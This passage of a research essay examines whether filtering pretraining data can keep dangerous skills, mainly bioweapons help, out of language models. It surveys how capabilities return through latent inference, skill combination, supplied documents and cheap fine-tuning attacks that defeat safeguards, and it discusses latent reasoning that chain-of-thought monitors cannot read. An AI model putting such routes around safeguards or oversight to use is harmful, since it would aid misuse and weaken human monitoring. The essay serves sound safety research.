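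The developer would then have to retrain the model without the high-scoring documents to find out whether they mattered. Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models for checks of this kind, which took about 5,700 hours on specialised chips. Doing the same with large models would take far too much computing. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways, which would let developers use small models instead. But Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on more abstractly related text, so tests on a small model may miss some of the documents from which a large one would learn the skill.

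## By which routes can a missing capability come back?

A developer might remove every document that teaches a dangerous skill and still end up with a model that has the skill. The model could infer the missing knowledge from hints in the remaining text, combine skills it learned separately, or work out the answer from general science. Even if the model can do none of these, a user can supply the missing knowledge after training.

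### Inference from scattered hints

Suppose a filter removes every statement of how much tin goes into bell bronze. A person might still work out the proportion by comparing enough foundry invoices, customs records and chemical analyses of broken bells. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model can do something similar during training, without seeing the separate pieces of evidence side by side.

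Researchers gave code names such as "City 50337" to five well-known cities, including Paris and Tokyo. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 examples per city, each giving its distance or direction from a named city. The named cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single example revealed much about the location. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that the models couldn't match them with memorised figures. When asked which city a code name stood for, with none of the examples in the prompt, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to answer multiple-choice questions about local food, giving the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

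The models did less well on harder puzzles. After training on the outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions, they could write down most of the simple ones, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. When the examples came from a mixture of two functions with no names, the models identified the pair more often than chance but did badly. In another test, they had to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, which takes at least 122 flips with 90 per cent confidence. The models did not state the figure very accurately, but the probabilities they gave leaned in the right direction in 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and in all eight versions of the more capable GPT-4.

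GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. The researchers got similar results on one task with Llama 3, an open-weight model. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) points to a related finding by Betley and colleagues, whose models could describe the behaviour they had learned from fine-tuning. That finding is evidence for the same general ability, but it doesn't replicate the city experiment.

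The inference seems to happen during training, not when someone asks the question. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them. A developer who watched only the model's prompts and answers would therefore see no sign of the hints.

Treutlein and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to do this with anything that matters for safety, because that would take much more complex inference. Models have improved so much since then that this is no longer very reassuring. A better reason for doubt is that the hints in the experiment were unusually convenient. The models trained on thousands of clear examples about one puzzle, whereas real hints would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. The models had also already learned a great deal about Paris, and only had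 to infer that a new label referred to it. A successful filter would remove the equivalent of that knowledge about Paris. The arithmetic tests weaken this objection, because the models also did well on functions such as *x* + 883, which were probably rare in their earlier training data, although the models had certainly already learned to add.

A longer list could partly close this route. Influence scores might show which invoices and customs records revealed the proportion of tin, and the developer could then withhold those too. But each hint is harmless by itself and probably useful for something else, so the list would soon fill up with ordinary text.

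### Combining skills that never appeared together

A model may keep every ingredient of a dangerous skill because each ingredient has harmless uses. This matters if the model can combine ingredients that no training document combined. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that large models must do this all the time. With 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 400 trillion ways to choose four of them, far more than any training set could illustrate. A model that can handle even a tenth of those combinations cannot have seen most of those it handles during training.

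They treat text as a collection of passages, each of which takes a fixed number of randomly chosen skills to understand. They also rely on scaling laws, the observed patterns in how loss falls as models and their training data grow. Part of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The rest reflects misunderstanding, and it roughly halves when the model and its training data each grow tenfold.

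Suppose a model misunderstands 10 per cent of passages. If we join the passages at random into pairs, it will misunderstand something in at most 20 per cent of the pairs. A model ten times as large misunderstands 5 per cent of passages and therefore at most 10 per cent of pairs, so it handles pairs at least as well as the smaller model handled single passages. A pair of passages takes twice as many skills to understand, and we can also group those skills into pairs. The calculation of how well the smaller model had mastered single skills now gives the same result for the larger model and pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the result to groups of four.

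This argument is clever, but it is less useful to a developer than it seems. It shows that a model is competent at most combinations of skills, but not which ones, and the developer is worried about one in particular. It also covers only text of the same kind as the training data, and a filter makes questions about the withheld subject unlike that data. Finally, it assumes that the model has met each individual skill in training. The theory is therefore a reason to remove at least one of the skills from the training data completely, since removing only the documents that combine them may not be enough.

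Experiments on combining two facts, the simplest case, have given mixed results. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on these facts in separate documents, with 30 different wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer. The test used the combined questions for the other 243 pairs. The models answered most of them correctly when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they could recall each fact separately.

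The order of the layers that store the two facts probably doesn't explain this. A model processes text through a series of layers, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But about half of the pairs should be in the right order by luck, which would give roughly 50 per cent accuracy. Forcing the marriages into the earlier layers and the birthplaces into the later ones didn't help either. Balesni and colleagues suspect instead that the models learned "Hay" as an answer to produce, in a form they could not use to look up anything else.

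In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for a similar explanation in small models they trained from scratch on invented facts. These models could use a fact as the final step of a new combination only if it had already been the final step of another combination during training. If the fact had appeared only by itself, the models failed no matter how long they were trained. Their upper layers had learned to output a finished answer but not to look up another fact. The failure largely disappeared when the researchers ran the text through the same layers twice, so it depends on the network's design.

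A developer cannot rely on leaving both ingredients in the training data and removing only the documents that connect them, because this failure has too many exceptions. Balesni and colleagues got correct immediate answers when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and when a model had learned one fact from fine-tuning and the other from pretraining. For example, they taught a model that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The models answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with about 65 per cent when the question named Scala, or whatever the favourite was, directly.

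Newer models are also much better at connecting facts without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of these two-fact questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. With three facts, the figures were 3.9 and 34 per cent, and with four, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's scores benefited from a long string of meaningless numbers after the question, which apparently let it do more computation before answering. There is a small chance that Gemini sometimes used hidden reasoning, because users can't fully turn its reasoning off.

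For a developer worried about misuse, the results with written reasoning matter more than the two-hop failures. An attacker has no reason to demand an immediate answer, and a model that writes out the intermediate step can usually work out the next one. The two-hop failures are more relevant to people who want to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, which is why Balesni and colleagues studied them.

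A longer list can close this route if it contains a cut, meaning a set of ingredients that includes at least one from every combination that would work. When every ingredient is a broad subject such as acoustics or programming, removing a cut also removes a lot of useful knowledge.

### Working the answer out afresh

Filtering can only remove results that someone has written down, and a model that can make discoveries may work out a result without having read it. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, tested something similar with people in the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from May 1964 to April 1967. It paid three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. They spent three person-years on the work. According to a heavily redacted summary, the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design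 credible.

The physicists had some advantages that a filtered model might lack. They had a full education in physics and some technical support, and they knew that such weapons worked, so they could be sure the problem had a solution. Their task also ended at the design, so they did not have to build a weapon. Still, keeping the finished instructions secret did not stop three beginners from working out a credible design of their own.

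AI systems have now produced results that no document contained, at least in mathematics. In August, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist who studies quantum computing, wrote that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerns how much harder a game becomes when players who share quantum entanglement have to win many copies of it at once.

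In each of these cases, the solvers knew the prerequisites but not the conclusion. The OpenAI model had presumably trained on much of the mathematics leading up to these problems, just as the physicists had studied physics. The examples are strong evidence that removing only the instructions is not enough to prevent a capability from returning, but much weaker evidence that removing the specialised knowledge behind them would also fail. Nobody has shown that a model could solve the quantum games problem after training on text with all quantum computing theory removed.

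Mathematics is also unusually well suited to being derived afresh, because a system can check a proof without leaving the computer. Attacks on software are similar, since a program can try one and immediately check whether it worked. This may be another reason Moonshot's filtering had only a modest effect on hacking.

Other knowledge has to come from measurement. A model that knows metals contract as they cool cannot deduce exactly how much a particular bronze will shrink in a particular mould, so somebody has to cast it and measure the result. The same limit applies to protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, knowledge of one viral family helped the models little with others. Viral proteins result from a long evolutionary history, and nobody can work out their sequences from general biology.

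Filtering should therefore be most durable when the missing items are measurements or practical judgement learned at the laboratory bench. A longer list can keep published measurements out of the training data, but it can block a derivation only by removing the general science it starts from, which no developer would do. Most dangerous skills probably need both derivable knowledge and items of the first kind, so a model might derive the outline of a procedure but lack the measurements it needs to succeed.

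### Putting the missing text in the prompt

A user who has the missing numbers can give them to the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of papers from the hazard-related biology collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not read the summary and trivial for one who had. Although the filtered models had never learned the subject, they did well when the summary was in the prompt.

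Circuit breaking, which had failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia, was more useful here. Models with this safeguard did badly even when the supplied text contained the answer. The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering resists fine-tuning and circuit breaking resists supplied text. But none of the models O'Brien and colleagues tested, including those with both safeguards, resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

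They point out that a user who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model adds little. This is convincing for questions whose answers are in the passage, but less so for long technical tasks, where a model might connect the passage with much that the user doesn't know. Their test required little beyond reading comprehension, so it can't show how much a filtered model would help with such a task.

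The same ability can help a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model for everybody and give the model access to a database of the withheld text only when it is working for a trusted user.

Filtering training data cannot stop a user from pasting in a document, but filtering more of it might make the document less useful. The filtered models in this experiment still had plenty of general biology knowledge, which must have helped them interpret the summaries. A model without the specialised background might need a textbook as well as the summary, and might make more mistakes in applying it. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary how much background the models had.

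### Teaching the model after its release

Anyone who has an open-weight model can also keep training it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazard-related biology papers, or about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The models' scores on the hazard questions improved over the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not improve the scores.

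This was much better than earlier safeguards had achieved, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The protein researchers estimate that one run costs less than 100 dollars, assuming the 17 hours covered all four runs. If each run took that long, it would cost about 170 dollars at the same prices. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 could easily run thousands more.

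They think an attacker would have more trouble finding the right text. Judging by the cost of WMDP, they suggest a good collection of hazardous text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good the collection has to be. A mediocre set of papers from an ordinary library might restore most of the capability an attacker wants.

Attackers hardly face this obstacle with protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing cost of matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral proteins at $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. At the same prices, the cost was about $15 for the model with 650 million weights and just over $1 for the one with 150 million. The larger models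 learned faster at each step, but filtering had also reduced their ability to predict viral proteins more.

The researchers suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, it would reach about $16,000 to $26,000 for a model with a trillion weights, which would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. This extrapolation is crude because it relies on only a few model sizes, with one pretraining run for each, so the true figure could be very different.

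Some of the lost ability came back without any of the withheld data. The researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, all of which the filter had allowed. The model also got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, closing 63 per cent of the original gap between it and the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33 per cent. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had an effect. A plausible explanation is that the model learned the task itself, which is much the same for any protein. Wikipedia articles had no comparable effect on the language models.

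### Raising the price of recovery

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make recovery harder by training against the removed subject. Their method, DETER, uses some of the text that a filter has removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, it takes one step in the opposite direction on strongly medical text, to make the model worse at predicting that text. The ordinary steps in between help preserve the model's other abilities.

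The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, an attacker then needed to make each model match an unfiltered one of the same size.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
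| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Compared with document filtering, DETER tripled the amount of text an attacker needed for the smallest model and increased it about 20-fold for the largest. Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others, but the trend was already clear at 521 million weights. DETER did moderate damage to neighbouring knowledge. It raised the largest model's loss on biology questions by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, while document filtering raised it by 0.44 and token filtering by 1.01.

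DETER may also offer some protection against documents that the filter missed, because the suppression spread beyond the documents used for it. The models became worse at medical papers and exam questions from different sources.

Even after a twentyfold increase, the number of tokens needed to undo DETER is small. For the largest model it was 2.09 million, which is about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data, or very roughly the text of 15 to 20 novels. Every model in the experiment recovered within the attacker's budget.

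These filtered models recovered after 0.1 million tokens, while those of O'Brien and colleagues had not recovered after 305 million, but the studies measured different things. Predicting medical papers gets easier as soon as a model picks up their vocabulary and style, while answering specialised questions takes particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi saw some of this difference in their own models. When they continued the attack well past the point of recovery, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones, but no worse than the token-filtered ones. The advantage over token filtering in the table may therefore not last for the abilities an attacker cares about.

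A longer list cannot close this route either, because it affects only what the developer trains on, though it can give the attacker more to collect. If a developer withholds a whole branch of a subject instead of a few manuals, the attacker has to find that branch and train on it. That could be a serious obstacle if the text is scattered or secret, but hardly one if it is in a public database.

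## How much assurance can tests of a filtered model give?

A developer who has tried to close these routes still has to find out whether the model lacks the target capability, usually by testing it. A model that does badly on a test may lack the skill, but it may also have refused to cooperate, mishandled the format, or needed a tool that a real user would have given it. Tests can also overstate a model's capability, because a model can score well with very little knowledge of the subject.

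### Choosing the longest answer

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four options gets 46 per cent of WMDP's biology questions right. Their unfiltered model scored only 53 per cent. Three larger models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50 and 55 per cent. One of them, Llama 3.3, was reportedly trained only on data from before the questions were published, so memorised answers probably don't explain its score.

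If a filtered model scores 40 per cent on such a test, we can't tell how much biology it knows, so O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters on two corrected versions. One drops the 405 questions that all three larger models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. Three models guessing independently would all have been right on only about 20 questions, so the options in most of the 405 must contain clues to the answer. The correction is imperfect because it kept any question that even one of the three models missed. It may also have removed some fair questions in which only one option was a true statement, since recognising that statement takes some biology.

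The other version hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length. This doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above". OpenAI's o3 identified 197 questions that could not be adapted, which left 1,076.

The two versions sometimes give different results about which safeguard works better. Circuit breaking gave lower scores than filtering when the model could see the answer options, but higher scores when it could not. The format also affects comparisons between ordinary models. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model by eight points on the full set of questions, but the two were level when the options were hidden.

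Two further experiments suggest that scores can rise without any new knowledge. In one, O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the models' internal activity, using changes tuned to produce right answers to 32 practice questions. This attack worked surprisingly well on filtered models when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. In the other experiment, they used a language model to rewrite hazard-related papers so that they were false, then added them to the training data. Filtered models trained on these papers often did better on the hazard questions. False papers should not teach true answers, so the most likely explanation is that the models became familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the test.

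Hiding the options can understate a model's knowledge, because the model may assign a low probability to the test's wording of an answer it has learned. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72 per cent on the full set and only 46 per cent with the options hidden. The filtered models' chance-level scores on this version are therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than they appear. When the two versions give different results, a cautious developer should go by the one on which the model looks more capable.

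### Facts and long tasks

Both versions test knowledge of facts, but someone who can answer questions about bronze may still be unable to cast a bell. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives an example of how knowledge of facts can differ from the ability to carry out tasks.

Biosecurity specialists wrote 33 questions about biological weapons for this evaluation. Opus 4 did better than human experts on 17 of them, compared with 18 for two earlier models, and Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at 27. But Opus 4 was much better than its predecessor at two long virology tasks, which involved designing a workflow and laboratory protocols. It scored 0.83 on one, taking the best of five attempts, and a score above 0.8 counted as a sign of dangerous ability. It scored 0.72 on the other, which called for further evaluation. The results from the 33 questions alone would have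 suggested that nothing had changed. Some of the difference may be noise, since Anthropic considers the grading of those questions unreliable.

A filtered model could easily show the same pattern. Filtering removes facts but leaves most of the model's general ability to plan, search for information and correct mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues did not test for this, and had not trained their models to follow instructions as a chatbot or agent would.

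A more direct test is to give people a model and see how much it helps them. Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's analysis had suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but with such small groups another trial could have come out above it, and Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out danger. The trial may also have overstated the danger, because every participant made critical mistakes and writing a plan requires neither materials nor laboratory skill.

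A developer could adapt this trial to evaluate a filter by adding a group that uses a filtered model. Comparing that group's performance with that of a group using an unfiltered model would show how much practical help the filter had removed, which a drop of a few points on a multiple-choice test cannot show.

### Bringing out hidden ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out abilities a model doesn't show by default. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 without refusal training, let them reason for longer, gave them search and research tools, and rewrote its prompts after studying the failures. Testers can't easily know in advance which of these choices will help. On one virology task, the finished model outscored the versions without refusal training. Anthropic allows for such surprises by giving its decision-makers the scores that any version achieved.

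A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. On a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. The company relied on the average, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. This is sensible for biology, but it would be a mistake for hacking, where an attacker can run every attempt and see which one works.

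Testers can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, however hard they try. If a model completes 60 per cent of a set of tasks, it can do at least that much, but someone with a better prompt or tool might get more out of it. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks to be as strong as possible, but they say the results are still only a lower bound and think different attacks could well extract more.

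Fine-tuning is one of the strongest forms of elicitation. Roland and colleagues used it to distinguish ability that a method had removed from ability that it had only suppressed. They fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens in their main experiments, and kept the version that best predicted text on the subject. If ability returns after so little training, the method had probably only suppressed it. But a model can also learn new material from fine-tuning, and they expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the ability even in a filtered model.

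Fine-tuning on unrelated text avoids this ambiguity. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not undo the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models, which is some of the best evidence that those models really lacked the knowledge. Chen and colleagues left testing for recovery through fine-tuning or prompting to future work, so we don't know how much of the reduction they measured would survive an attack.

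### The argument that a model is unable

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One kind is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe enough because it could not do the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers that treat resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence of inability, since it suggests that the model lacks the internal mechanisms for the harmful behaviour. They see their work as progress towards such arguments for models whose weights stay private. For open-weight models, they describe filtering and circuit breaking only as useful safeguards that an attacker can still break.

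For a filtered model, an inability argument needs four premises:

1. The list of prerequisites is complete, so that the developer can choose a cut from it.
2. The filter caught enough of the material in that cut.
3. No other route leads to the skill.
4. The tests would have revealed the skill if the model had it.

A developer can check the list of prerequisites by asking a second group of experts to write one independently. If the second group thinks of no route that the first missed, that suggests the list is complete, although both groups may have missed the same routes because they learned from the same textbooks. The developer can also test whether single items are necessary by withholding them from training in experiments on harmless stand-in capabilities.

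The evidence about the filter should be its recall for each item on the list, measured on documents that the filter did not help select. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98.0 per cent of a test set of hazard-related papers and rewritten versions of them. When they added about 1,000 relevant web documents, its recall rose to 98.2 per cent. But they had drawn those documents from ones the keyword list had already flagged, so it could hardly have missed any. These figures show that the keyword list works on scientific papers, but not how much relevant material it missed on the web.

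The premise that there is no other route to the skill is the hardest to support, because it covers routes that nobody has thought of. The best evidence would probably come from skilled people who try to get the skill out of the model by any method, with search tools and documents of their choice, and fail. That evidence can go out of date, since a better search tool may open a route even if the model hasn't changed. For an open-weight model, the premise is false if an attacker has enough of the withheld text and the means to train on it. The developer then has to limit the argument to attackers who lack either the text or the means.

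The simplest way to check the tests is to give them to an unfiltered model of the same size, which should pass. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model did little better than chance, so their filtered model's low score can't show that filtering removed a dangerous skill. Developers could also hide a harmless skill in a model and see whether their testers find it.

### Twenty judgements

Suppose a cut is meant to break 20 routes by removing a different item from each. An expert has judged that each route fails without its item, and each judgement is 95 per cent likely to be right. If the judgements are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. One mistake is enough to leave a route open, so the cut is probably flawed. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole cut, the developer would need each judgement to be about 99.7 per cent likely to be right.

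Real judgements are unlikely to be independent, because the same experts make many of them, using the same papers and the same ideas about how models learn. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the experts understand the subject well, in which case each judgement is 99 per cent likely to be right, and a 10 per cent chance that they have misunderstood something basic, in which case each is 59 per cent likely to be right. Any single judgement is still 95 per cent likely to be right, but the probability that all 20 are right is now 74 per cent. Other patterns of dependence could put that probability anywhere from zero to 95 per cent.

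Shared misunderstandings raise the chance of success in this example, but they make the failures worse. When the experts have misunderstood the subject, about eight of the 20 judgements are wrong. Shared misunderstandings also make backups less useful. If the developer removes two items from every route, so that either is enough to break it, the chance of success rises from 36 to 95 per cent when the judgements are independent, but only from 74 to 90 per cent when errors come from a shared misunderstanding. In both cases the developer has to give up more harmless knowledge.

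Tests can reduce some of the doubt about whether the cut worked. Suppose the probability that it worked is the original 36 per cent, and that a test would reveal the skill 90 per cent of the time if the cut had failed and never if it had worked. If the test doesn't reveal the skill, the probability that the cut worked rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.1), or 85 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the test would have to reveal the skill about 97 per cent of the time when the cut had failed. If it revealed the skill only half the time, the probability would rise to just 53 per cent. Developers rarely know how often their own tests would reveal the skill, and running several tests with the same weakness adds little assurance.

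These calculations also assume that the developer knows all the routes. Any chance of an unlisted route that the tests would miss lowers the final figure.

### Claude Opus 4 and later models

In the online discussion of Jerry Wei's remarks about filtering, one commenter wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4. The aim was supposedly to keep the model below Anthropic's risk threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model did not end up clearly below that threshold.

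Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that the result was inconclusive. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed stronger protections but could not rule it out. Anthropic's policy requires those protections unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold, so Anthropic applied them as a precaution. It also noted that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to the threshold.

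The part of the comment about filtering is harder to confirm. Anthropic describes only general filtering methods for Opus 4's training data, without mentioning weapons. Its table of measures against misuse doesn't include a training data filter either, but that may be because the table covers protections for a model in use. Chen and colleagues published their filtering experiments three months after the release and did not connect them with Opus 4.

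The commenter may still be right, because Anthropic gives few details about its filters. If so, the filters did not provide enough assurance, but they may have removed some dangerous ability. To find out whether they did, we would need to compare Opus 4 with a version trained on unfiltered data.

Anthropic has not placed more recent models below the equivalent threshold either. Its *Model Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in September or October 2026. Anthropic treats all three as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and its summaries of their training data again mention only general filtering. It tested Haiku 5.5, a small model built for speed, in this area using only automated tests, without human experts or participants. On four of these tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, an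 earlier and larger model, but below Opus 5. Those results were enough for Anthropic to decide to apply the safeguards. To leave them off, it would have needed evidence that Haiku 5.5 could not give such help, even to people trying hard to get it.
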